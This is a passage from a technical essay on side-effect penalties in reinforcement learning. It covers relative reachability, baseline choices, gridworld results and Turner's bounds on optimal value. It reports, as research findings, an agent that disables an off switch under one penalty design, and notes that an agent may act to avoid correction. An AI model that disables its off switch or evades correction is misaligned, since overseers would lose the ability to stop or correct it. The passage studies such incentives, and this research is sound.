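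$$d_{\text{RR}}(c;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(\rho(b;s) - \rho(c;s),\, 0\big)$$

In the vase example, again with baseline I, the calculation is as follows.

| Current state | Loss for I | Loss for J | Loss for B | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 | 0.19/3 ≈ 0.063 |
| B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0 | 1.9/3 ≈ 0.633 |

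J is easier to reach from J than from I, but this gain doesn't offset the lost reachability of other states. Likewise, breaking the vase makes B easier to reach, but this doesn't offset the losses either.

Relative reachability grows with the number of vases broken. Krakovna and colleagues consider two vases and an agent that can break either, which gives four states. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes the two states in which that vase is intact unreachable, so relative reachability is 1/2. The calculation extends to any number of vases because each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can still reach. Breaking $k$ vases therefore gives $1 - 2^{-k}$.

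This is an improvement on unreachability, but the penalty levels off quickly. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the agent could then break the other ninety with almost no further penalty.

Relative reachability also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. In the three-state example without discounting, breaking the vase makes two of the three states unreachable. If the robot could still walk between the rooms afterwards and the model recorded its location, there would be four states. Breaking the vase would then make two of the four unreachable, and the penalty would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps based on human feedback. That would make the measure less arbitrary, but it would require the kind of information about human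 preferences that a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The product inequality

In both rows of the table, relative reachability is smaller than unreachability. This is always the case, and the reason is another version of the argument about travelling first. For any three states,

$$\rho(x;z) \ge \rho(x;y)\,\rho(y;z)$$

To derive this, let an agent in $x$ follow the best policy for reaching $y$ and, on arrival, switch to the best policy for reaching $z$. Its travel time to $z$ is at most the sum of the two trips' durations, and less if it passes through $z$ on the way to $y$. The second trip's duration doesn't depend on the first's, so the expected value of $\gamma$ to the power of the sum is the product of the two expected values, $\rho(x;y)\,\rho(y;z)$. The best policy from $x$ to $z$ does at least as well as this plan.

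In the vase example, every path from J to B goes through I, so the inequality holds with equality: $0.81 = 0.9 \times 0.9$. Going from I to B by way of J is a detour, which makes the inequality strict, since $0.9 > 0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $-\log \rho$ satisfies the triangle inequality. Similar results appear in later work on agents that learn to reach goals. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) explains the triangle inequality for optimal values by noting that plans through a given waypoint are only some of the available plans. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) proves a version in terms of discounted visits.

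Now apply the inequality to a trip from the current state $c$ to any state $s$ by way of the baseline $b$. Since $\rho(c;s) \ge \rho(c;b)\,\rho(b;s)$,

$$\rho(b;s) - \rho(c;s) \le \big(1 - \rho(c;b)\big)\,\rho(b;s) \le 1 - \rho(c;b)$$

No state's reachability falls by more than the unreachability of the baseline, so the average can't exceed it either:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(c;b) \le d_{\text{UR}}(c;b)$$

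For $s = b$, the loss is $1 - \rho(c;b)$, because $\rho(b;b) = 1$. Unreachability is therefore the largest loss over all states, while relative reachability is the average loss. An agent that can easily return to the baseline has lost little of its ability to reach any other state. The discounted bound of 2020 extends this conclusion from reaching single states to every reward function.

### Choosing the baseline

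The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. Safe exploration methods use it, and it works well when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built an environment called Sushi to show what can go wrong otherwise. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach the starting state or any other state that contains the dish. An agent with a relative reachability penalty can avoid this loss by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

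The follow-up paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gives a formal definition. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete a possible future task, and each task consists of reaching a certain state. An incentive to interfere exists if an agent with no current task could earn more of this extra reward by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing. In their example, a state $x_0$ turns irreversibly into $x_1$ by default, but the agent can prevent the change. It has an incentive to do so whenever

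$$F(x_0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(x_1)$$

where $F$ is the probability that each state will be the future goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent interferes unless $x_1$ is at least ten times as likely to be the goal as $x_0$.

One way to remove this incentive is to compare the current state with the inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses nothing by letting them eat it. The 2020 paper proves that, in deterministic environments, a reward based on this comparison never gives an incentive to interfere. The reward for each future goal $s$ is then the smaller of $\rho(c;s)$ and $\rho(b;s)$, which creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

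The inaction baseline has a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In the Vase environment, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With a discounted measure, the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact, so it does best to collect the reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

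The stepwise inaction baseline, which comes from attainable utility preservation, is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent is penalized at most once for the rescue and has no reason to reverse it.

But a comparison of just the two present states would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine that the agent does nothing from now on and follow what happens from both states. If $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the states reached after $k$ such steps in a deterministic environment, the version of relative reachability for this baseline is

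$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_s \max\left((1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big[\rho(b_k;s) - \rho(c_k;s)\big],\; 0\right)$$

The vase on the belt now counts against the agent at the moment it puts it there.

Even this correction fails in a case from the 2020 paper. An agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door adds the projected breakage to the agent's penalty, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent would compare the result with a house whose door had stayed shut, and would close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to recommending a baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

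Closing the door is a form of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that some short-term offsetting is desirable for this reason. They worry more about agents that try to reverse changes made long ago, after other people have relied on those changes when making decisions.

It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. If the agent is driving on a winding road, the no-op soon leads to a crash, and spilling coffee in the car is harmless by comparison. One could use "keep following the road" as the default instead, but this is specific to driving. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight of the penalty are all difficult to choose in practice.

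### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations of baseline and measure in small gridworlds. The third environment, Box, comes from an earlier collection of safety tests. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest path and push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push the box to the right. Strictly speaking, the push to the right is also irreversible, because the agent can move the box back but then ends up on the other side of it.

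Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. For each penalty and environment, they tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance in the last 100 episodes. They measured performance by what the designer really wants, which the agents could not observe, and scaled it so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and the undesired behaviour 0. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

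The table gives results for the discounted measures with $\gamma = 0.99$. "High" means a score that Krakovna and colleagues describe as good or near-optimal.

| Penalty | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Unreachability | Starting state | No interference | High | 0 |
| Unreachability | Inaction | High | 0 | 0 |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | High | High | 0 |
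| Relative reachability | Starting state | 0 | High | High |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | High | 0 | High |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | High | High | High |

Unreachability fails in Box with every baseline. The agent incurs the maximum penalty whichever way it pushes the box, so it takes the shortest path. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is elsewhere.

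In Sushi, unreachability with the starting-state baseline doesn't cause interference, but only because the starting state becomes unreachable no matter what the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent without a penalty scores 0.8 because both routes to the goal are equally long and it usually happens to leave the dish alone.

Relative reachability without discounting also does well in all three environments with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent receives no penalty for it and has nothing to offset.

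The failures in this table are more informative than the successes. A score of 0 means none of the eight weights prevented the undesired behaviour. A high score means at least one weight worked, but Krakovna and colleagues found it by measuring the true performance, which a designer might not be able to do in a realistic setting. They also designed Sushi and Vase to illustrate problems they already had in mind, and they say there may be other bad incentives they haven't considered.

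The 2020 paper confirmed the result for Box by testing agents rewarded for keeping the starting state reachable. These agents caused as many side effects as agents without the reward, both in Box and in two puzzles where they had to collect coins without pushing boxes into irrecoverable positions. All these tasks require some irreversible action, so the agents lost the reward whether or not they caused side effects. Agents that used the future-task reward with exact values caused no side effects in Box or the smaller puzzle.

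Exact relative reachability is feasible only in tiny environments because it requires a value for every pair of states. In the larger coin puzzle, the exact version of the future-task reward ran out of memory. When a neural network estimated the values instead, agents with the extra reward still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for agents without it.

### From states to reward functions

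Relative reachability treats the ability to reach each state as something of value. Krakovna and colleagues generalize it to a family of value-difference measures:

$$d_{\text{VD}}(c;b) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(c)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over a set of sources of value, $V_x(s)$ is the value of state $s$ according to $x$, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ converts each difference into a penalty. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, with $V_x(s) = \rho(s;x)$, equal weights $1/|\mathcal{S}|$ and $f(d) = \max(d,0)$. The sources can also be arbitrary reward functions, with optimal value in place of reachability. Attainable utility preservation takes this approach with $f(d) = |d|$, so it penalizes gains in value as well as losses.

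The choice of $f$ can change what the agent does. In another test, an off switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, but the agent could disable the switch. With the inaction baseline and $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, relative reachability led the agent to disable it. The episode would have ended if the agent had done nothing, so disabling the switch only made more states reachable, and $\max(d,0)$ ignores such gains. With $f(d) = |d|$, the agent left the switch alone. However, $|d|$ also discourages useful changes, and in Vase with the inaction baseline it caused offsetting even without discounting.

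In the vase example, each state can have its own reward function, which gives 1 for every step spent in that state and 0 elsewhere. The robot can stay in any state once it arrives, so the optimal value is $\rho(s;x)/(1-\gamma)$, or ten times the discounted reachability. With equal weights, $f(d) = \max(d,0)$ and baseline I, moving to J gives about 0.63 and breaking the vase gives about 6.33. With $f(d) = |d|$, they give about 0.97 and 6.67.

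The largest single loss of value is 1 for moving to J and 10 for breaking the vase. Each loss is exactly ten times the corresponding unreachability of I. This follows from the product inequality for these three reward functions, but a designer may choose functions that give different rewards in many states, including those the agent passes through on its way. The product inequality does not directly bound the loss for such functions.

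## 2020: a discounted bound that holds for every reward function

In the appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues prove a bound that covers all these reward functions at once. Suppose that the agent can get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps with probability 1, and from $s'$ to $s$ in $k_2$ steps with probability 1. Then

$$\max_{R \in [0,1]^{\mathcal{S}}} \big|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\big| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

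The maximum is over every reward function that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. The last expression is the upper bound on optimal value. The strict inequality requires $\gamma > 0$, because with $\gamma = 0$ only the present reward counts and both sides equal 1.

In the vase example, the robot can get from either room to the other in one step, so the rooms' optimal values differ by at most 1 for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. The reward function that gives reward only in J reaches this bound.

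The result, Proposition 1, is a small part of a mostly experimental paper. When Turner and colleagues submitted the paper to the machine learning conference NeurIPS, the reviewers found the experiments significant but the theoretical results unclear, and someone suggested dropping the theory section. In the published version, the proposition is in an appendix. It reappears as Proposition B.1 in the doctoral thesis of Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, with the same proof and a supremum in place of the maximum.

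### The proof

Take any reward function $R$ with values between 0 and 1, and suppose some policy is sure to take the agent from $s$ to $s'$ within $k$ steps. An agent in $s$ can follow that policy until it arrives and then act optimally for $R$. If the trip takes $\tau$ steps, this plan is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\,V^*_R(s')$$

The optimal value of $s$ is at least this much. No reward is negative, so the first term is at least 0 and leaving it out can only lower the total. The agent arrives by step $k$, so $\gamma^\tau \ge \gamma^k$. Therefore

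$$V^*_R(s) \ge \gamma^k\, V^*_R(s')$$

Subtracting both sides from $V^*_R(s')$ reverses the inequality:

$$V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s) \le (1-\gamma^k)\,V^*_R(s')$$

Finally, $V^*_R(s')$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s) \le \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

Applying the same argument to the trip from $s'$ to $s$ bounds the difference in the other direction. The reward function affects only what the agent does after arriving, so the same trip works for every $R$.

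Turner and colleagues compress this into three lines. One of them replaces $V^*_R(s')$ by its upper bound in two terms at once, one of which is subtracted. This gives a valid upper bound because the two terms combine into $(1-\gamma^k)V^*_R(s')$, which increases with $V^*_R(s')$. Increasing the subtracted term alone would make the result smaller.

The proof requires non-negative rewards because it drops the rewards the agent collects on the way. Suppose that staying in J gives a reward of 1, each move between the rooms gives −2, and everything else gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, room J is still worth 10. From I, the robot does best to move to J and stay there, so I is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$. The two values differ by 3, although the rooms are one step apart.

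A bound for a single known reward function can include the rewards earned on the way. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same plan of travelling first in problems without discounting, but measures a trip by its expected cost instead of its expected length. This cost can be finite even when the agent never arrives. For instance, if the broken-vase state gave the full reward of 1 at every step, a robot stuck there would miss no reward. But the cost depends on the reward function, so no single value applies to all reward functions.

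The inequality $\gamma^\tau \ge \gamma^k$ holds because the robot is certain to reach $s'$. If it could get stuck on the way, it might never collect $V^*_R(s')$.

The derivation uses the upper limit on rewards only in its last step. Before that, the bound is $(1-\gamma^k)V^*_R(s')$, which is small if the destination $s'$ has a low optimal value. If J gives a reward of 0.2 per time step and the other states give none, the optimal value of J is 2, and that of I is at most $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ lower.

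### One-way and two-way bounds

Each half of the proof uses only one of the two trips. Write $G(s,s')$ for the worst-case gap, the largest amount by which $V^*_R(s')$ can exceed $V^*_R(s)$ over all reward functions with values between 0 and 1. If the agent can surely get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps, then

$$G(s,s') \le \frac{1-\gamma^{k_1}}{1-\gamma}$$

This one-way bound holds whether or not the agent can get back. Proposition 1 limits the absolute difference, so it must account for the trips in both directions and use the longer one.

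When one of the trips is impossible, the two-way bound does not apply, but the one-way bound for the other trip still does. Breaking the vase is an example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, B can be worth at most 1 more than I, because the robot can get from I to B in one step. It can't get from B to I, so the only limit on how far I's value can exceed B's is the ceiling of 10.

Both extremes occur. If only state I has a reward of 1, then I is worth 10 and B is worth 0. If only state B has a reward of 1, then B is worth 10 and I is worth 9, because the robot in I can break the vase and reach B one step later. Breaking the vase can therefore lower the optimal value by up to 10 and raise it by at most 1.

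The same is true of any deterministic action. If the action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the optimal value of $s$ already accounts for the option of reaching $s'$ one step later. Taking the action therefore can't raise optimal value by more than 1, but it can lower optimal value by as much as the ceiling if there is no way back. An agent in J needs two steps to break the vase, so the optimal value of B can exceed that of J by at most $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$.

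Turner and colleagues mention their proposition in connection with the reset policies of Eysenbach and colleagues. They note that an agent that keeps its initial state reachable limits how much optimal value it can destroy for the reward function the designers really wanted. Limiting side effects in this way requires only the one-way bound from the agent's current state to the initial state. This bound covers every reward function, so the designers don't need to know which one they wanted.

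Turner and colleagues add that an agent often can't keep the initial state reachable, because some changes are irreversible. The argument is also limited to rewards that depend on what the model's states record. Suppose they don't record scratches on the vase. A robot that scratches it and walks back to room I has returned to the model's initial state, so the bound doesn't limit the loss to someone who minds the scratch.

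### How large the bound is

The ceiling $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of all the powers of $\gamma$, starting with $\gamma^0 = 1$. Multiplying it by $\gamma^k$ gives the same sum without its first $k$ terms. The difference between the two is therefore

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}$$

This is the most an agent can collect in $k$ steps, and therefore the most it can miss by arriving $k$ steps late. Each of the $k$ terms is at most 1, so the bound is at most $k$. The bound also never exceeds the ceiling.

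The table gives the bound for $\gamma = 0.97$, which Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, and for $\gamma = 0.99$. The percentages are shares of the ceiling.

| Steps $k$ | $\gamma = 0.97$ (ceiling 33.33) | $\gamma = 0.99$ (ceiling 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 1.97 (6%) | 1.99 (2%) |
| 10 | 8.75 (26%) | 9.56 (10%) |
| 100 | 31.75 (95%) | 63.40 (63%) |

For short trips, the bound is close to $k$ and far below the ceiling. It passes half the ceiling at 23 steps with $\gamma = 0.97$ and at 69 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. For much longer trips, the bound is close to the ceiling, so knowing that the agent can reach the destination adds little.

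As $\gamma$ approaches 1, each of the $k$ terms approaches 1, so the bound approaches $k$. This agrees with Bartlett and Tewari's theorem for average rewards, under which such a trip limits the difference in bias to $k$. The ceiling grows without limit, so the bound's share of it, $1-\gamma^k$, approaches 0 for any fixed $k$. A ten-step delay therefore matters less and less to an agent that looks further ahead, but an irreversible change can still reduce its optimal value by the full ceiling.

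### Random and uncertain arrival

Many trips have no $k$ that guarantees arrival, such as the one through the sticking door. To extend the proof to them, keep $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$ instead of replacing it by $\gamma^k$, and count $\gamma^\tau$ as 0 if the agent never arrives. For any travelling policy $\pi$,

$$V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s) \le \big(1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^\tau]\big)\,V^*_R(s') \le \frac{1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^\tau]}{1-\gamma}$$

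The best policy for this purpose is the one with the largest $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^\tau]$, and that largest value is the discounted reachability $\rho(s;s')$. It follows that

$$G(s,s') \le \frac{1-\rho(s;s')}{1-\gamma}$$

The numerator is the unreachability of $s'$ from $s$. If some policy is certain to reach $s'$ from $s$ within $k$ steps, then $\rho(s;s') \ge \gamma^k$, so this bound is at least as tight as the earlier one.

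Under the survival interpretation of discounting, $\rho(s;s')$ is the agent's maximum probability of reaching $s'$ before the process ends. The bound is then the ceiling multiplied by the probability that the agent, acting to maximize its chance of reaching $s'$, doesn't reach it before the process ends.

The derivation treats the length of the trip separately from the value collected afterwards. This works because the future after arrival depends only on the state $s'$, and not on how long the agent took to get there. The same separation appears in work by de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025), *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory*. They study a controller that flips magnetic spins on a grid until all of them point the same way, and they prove a general formula for the value of a stationary deterministic policy. For rewards on states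 it reads

$$V^\pi_R(s) = R(s) + \sum_x R(x)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{\tau_{s\to x}}]}{1-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^{\tau_{x\to x}}]}$$

This formula counts arrivals only after the agent has taken a step, so $\tau_{x\to x}$ is the time until the agent is next in $x$. For a robot that moves from I to J and stays there, the reward in J has weight $0.9/(1-0.9) = 9$, which is the discounted number of visits to J. The dynamics affect a policy's value only through expected discounts of this kind.

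This expected discount depends on the whole distribution of the travel time, so two trips with the same mean length can give different bounds. As a function of $\gamma$, the expected discount is the travel time's probability generating function (*Optimal strategies for the growth of dual-seeded lattice structures*, 2025).

Suppose that the robot can try to repair the vase, and that each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/2. A success puts the robot in room I with the vase intact. With $\gamma = 0.9$, discounted reachability satisfies

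$$\rho(\text{B};\text{I}) = 0.9\,\big(0.5 + 0.5\,\rho(\text{B};\text{I})\big)$$

so $\rho(\text{B};\text{I}) = 0.45/0.55 \approx 0.818$, and the bound is about 1.82. No number of steps makes the repair certain, so Proposition 1 does not apply here. The mean repair time is 2 steps. With Jensen's inequality, as in Ross's proof, the mean alone gives the bound $(1-0.9^2)/0.1 = 1.9$. This is correct but slightly weaker, because it ignores the variation in the repair time.

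Now suppose the robot has enough glue for only one attempt, which again succeeds with probability 1/2. If the attempt fails, the vase stays broken forever. The mean repair time is infinite, so it gives no bound below the ceiling. But discounted reachability is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, which gives a bound of $(1-0.45)/0.1 = 5.5$. This is the average of a loss of 1 if the repair works and a loss of 10 if it doesn't.

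The next table compares these cases with three others, including the average-reward example's glue, which works on one attempt in twenty. The bounds limit how much the optimal value of state I can exceed that of state B.

| Repair | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain, one step | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated attempts, each with probability 1/2 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Repeated attempts, each with probability 1/20 | 6.90 | 16.81 |
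| One attempt, with probability 1/2 | 5.50 | 50.50 |
| None | 10 | 100 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the slow repair has a larger bound than the single attempt. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the single attempt has the larger bound, because the agent has more time to keep trying the slow repair. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bounds for repeated attempts approach the mean repair times of 2 and 20 steps, while the bound for the single attempt keeps growing and stays at about half the ceiling.

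Chance also weakens the limit on gains. Suppose an action leads to $s'$ with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a dead end, and there is no other way to reach $s'$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, then $\rho(s;s') = 0.09$, and the bound allows $s'$ to be worth up to 9.1 more than $s$. An agent that reaches $s'$ by luck may end up much better off than it was, which can't happen in one step when the outcome is certain.

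In the notation for side effects, with current state $c$ and baseline $b$, the extended bound is

$$G(c,b) \le \frac{d_{\text{UR}}(c;b)}{1-\gamma}$$

Although unreachability worked badly as a penalty in the Box environment, a low unreachability guarantees that the agent has lost little value for any reward function between 0 and 1. Relative reachability gives a much weaker guarantee. It is an average over states, and the baseline state contributes only $d_{\text{UR}}(c;b)/|\mathcal{S}|$ to it, so unreachability can be up to $|\mathcal{S}|$ times larger. In an environment with a million states, an action that makes only the baseline state unreachable may have a relative reachability of about one millionth. If the agent could have stayed in that state, the action loses all the value it could have obtained from a reward function that rewards only that state.

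The guarantee also requires reachability and reward to have the same discount factor. Krakovna and colleagues give reachability its own discount factor, which can equal 1. With a factor of 1, moving from I to J has an unreachability of 0, but the two rooms can still differ in value by 1.

### Other kinds of reward

For rewards between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the bounds above are multiplied by $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$. Turner applies this to two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty, whose optimal values therefore differ by at most $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ at any discount rate. If the reward function is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the average difference is strictly less than this bound.

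The rewards may also depend on the action or the next state, because the proof only requires that every step's reward lies within the range. In the example where staying in J earns 1 and every move earns −2, the range has width 3, so the bound for one step is 3. This equals the difference in optimal value between the two rooms.

The factor $r_{\max} - r_{\min}$ relies on adding the same constant to every reward, which needs more care in episodic tasks. An episodic task ends when the agent enters a terminal state, where the reward is 0 by the definition in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward stays at 0 after the end, the shift adds more to long episodes than to short ones.

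*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates the effect with an agent in a gridworld that gets a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is changed to +1 per step, the agent's best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

The bound fails in a similar case where the robot can finish its task by leaving the building from room J. Until it leaves, each step gives a reward of −2 in room I and −1 in room J. With $\gamma = 0.9$, J is worth −1, because the robot receives −1 and leaves. Room I is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -2.9$. The values differ by 1.9, although the rewards in the two rooms differ by only 1 and the robot can get from I to J in one step. Adding 2 to every reward would bring the rewards in the rooms into the range from 0 to 1, but the robot would then receive 1 for every step in J and would never leave.

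The solution is to treat the end of the episode as a state and include its reward of 0 in the range. The range is then from −2 to 0, and the bound is 2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same change for a different purpose. When a program learns rewards from human preferences, adding a constant to its estimates may not affect how well they fit the data, but it can change whether ending the episode is desirable. One fix is to add endless transitions with a reward of 0 after the end.

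Turner's thesis also has a version that needs no limit on rewards. It expresses a loss as a share of the difference between the best and the worst value that any policy can obtain from the starting state $s$. Multiplying the rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant leaves this share unchanged. Suppose that an agent follows some policy from $s$ for $t$ steps, after which it is sure to be able to return to $s$ in $k$ steps. A supervisor then replaces its policy with the best one for the true reward function. Turner proves that the agent loses at most a share of

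$$1 - \gamma^{t+k}$$

The proof compares the agent with one that first returns to $s$ and only then starts to act optimally, which can't be better than acting optimally straight away. Let $g$ be the expected discounted reward that this slower agent collects in the first $t+k$ steps. Its total is $g + \gamma^{t+k}V^*_R(s)$, so compared with the optimal value it loses

$$(1-\gamma^{t+k})\,V^*_R(s) - g = (1-\gamma^{t+k})\left(V^*_R(s) - \frac{g}{1-\gamma^{t+k}}\right)$$

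The fraction on the right is the value of going out and back forever. This policy is available, so its value is at least the worst possible value from $s$. The loss is therefore at most $1-\gamma^{t+k}$ times the difference between the best and worst values.

For example, suppose the robot starts in I and walks to J, where the supervisor corrects it. With $t = k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot loses at most 19%. If the true reward function gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, the best value from I is 9 and the worst is 0. After the detour, the robot reaches B at the third step, for a value of $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$. The loss is 1.71, exactly 19% of 9.

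Turner assumes here that the supervisor can give the agent any policy. He calls this optimistic, since an agent may act to avoid correction. The result also requires that the agent can return to $s$. If the agent must make an irreversible choice at its first step, then whichever option it picks, it may lose the whole difference between the best and worst values under some reward function.

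## How close the bound comes to the true worst case

The one-way bound is an upper limit, so the worst-case gap $G(s,s')$ could be much smaller than $(1-\rho(s;s'))/(1-\gamma)$. How much smaller depends on what the agent can do in $s'$ and whether it can do much the same from $s$ without going through $s'$.

### When the agent can stay where it arrives

Suppose the agent can stay in $s'$ for as long as it likes, and let the reward be 1 in $s'$ and 0 everywhere else. Then $s'$ is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, and $s$ is worth $\rho(s;s')$ times as much, because the agent earns nothing on the way. The difference between the two values equals the bound, so no tighter bound is possible:

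$$G(s,s') = \frac{1-\rho(s;s')}{1-\gamma}$$

The robot in the vase example can remain in any state it is in, so this formula gives the worst-case gap for every pair of states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are as follows.

| Present state $s$ | $s'$ = I | $s'$ = J | $s'$ = B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bounds for the different kinds of repair are exact for the same reason, since a robot that has repaired the vase can stay in room I.

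If the agent can't stay in $s'$, the same reward function still gives a lower limit on the gap. Let $\sigma$ be the largest expected discount on the agent's next return to $s'$. Then $s'$ is worth $1/(1-\sigma)$, and the gap is at least $(1-\rho(s;s'))/(1-\sigma)$. Consider a robot that has to alternate between two rooms. It returns to each room every two steps, so $\sigma = \gamma^2$, and the gap is at least

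$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, this gap is about 0.53. No other reward function produces a larger gap, because the two values always differ by $(R(s')-R(s))/(1+\gamma)$. The bound is 1, nearly twice the true worst case.

### Two states with a common successor

The bound can also be off by a much larger factor. Suppose the building has a front entrance and a back entrance. From either one, the robot's only move takes it into room I, and it can never go back out. It can't get from one entrance to the other, so discounted reachability is 0 in both directions and the bound is the ceiling of 10. But the value of each entrance is its own reward plus $0.9\,V^*_R(\text{I})$, so

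$$V^*_R(\text{back}) - V^*_R(\text{front}) = R(\text{back}) - R(\text{front}) \le 1$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 100, but the largest possible difference is still 1. Turner's thesis has a similar example, with two states from which every policy leads to the same future after the first step.

Reachability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for two states to have similar optimal values. This is another weakness of using unreachability as a penalty. If the baseline state is the back entrance and the robot is at the front entrance, the penalty is 1, its maximum, although the robot has lost at most one step's reward.

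### Visit distributions

To find the true worst case, we have to compare everything the agent can do from one state with everything it can do from the other. The visit distribution of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ lists the expected number of discounted visits to each state $x$:

$$f^{\pi,s}(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = x \mid s_0 = s)$$

Its entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In this notation, the value of the policy is $f^{\pi,s}\cdot R$, the visits weighted by the rewards. If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of visit distributions that stationary deterministic policies produce from $s$, then optimal value is

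$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}(s)} f\cdot R$$

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues treat these distributions as the agent's options. In the vase example, a robot in J has four options, written here with the states in the order I, J, B. It can stay in J, which gives (0, 10, 0); go to I and stay there, which gives (9, 1, 0); go to I and break the vase, which gives (0.9, 1, 8.1); or walk back and forth between J and I forever, which gives about (4.74, 5.26, 0). A robot in B has only one option, (0, 0, 10).

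The agent can also mix its options by choosing a policy at random at the start. The resulting visit distribution is the average of the policies' visit distributions, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. Mixing never raises the optimal value for a known reward function, but it matters for the formula below, which uses the set $\mathcal{C}(s)$ of all mixtures of options from $s$.

### The exact worst-case gap

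In the worst-case gap $G(s,s')$, both optimal values are maxima over options. Subtracting a maximum is the same as taking a minimum of the differences, so

$$\begin{aligned}
G(s,s') &= \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}(s')}\; \max_R\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{C}(s)}\; (f'-f)\cdot R \\
&= \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}(s')}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{C}(s)}\; \max_R\; (f'-f)\cdot R \\
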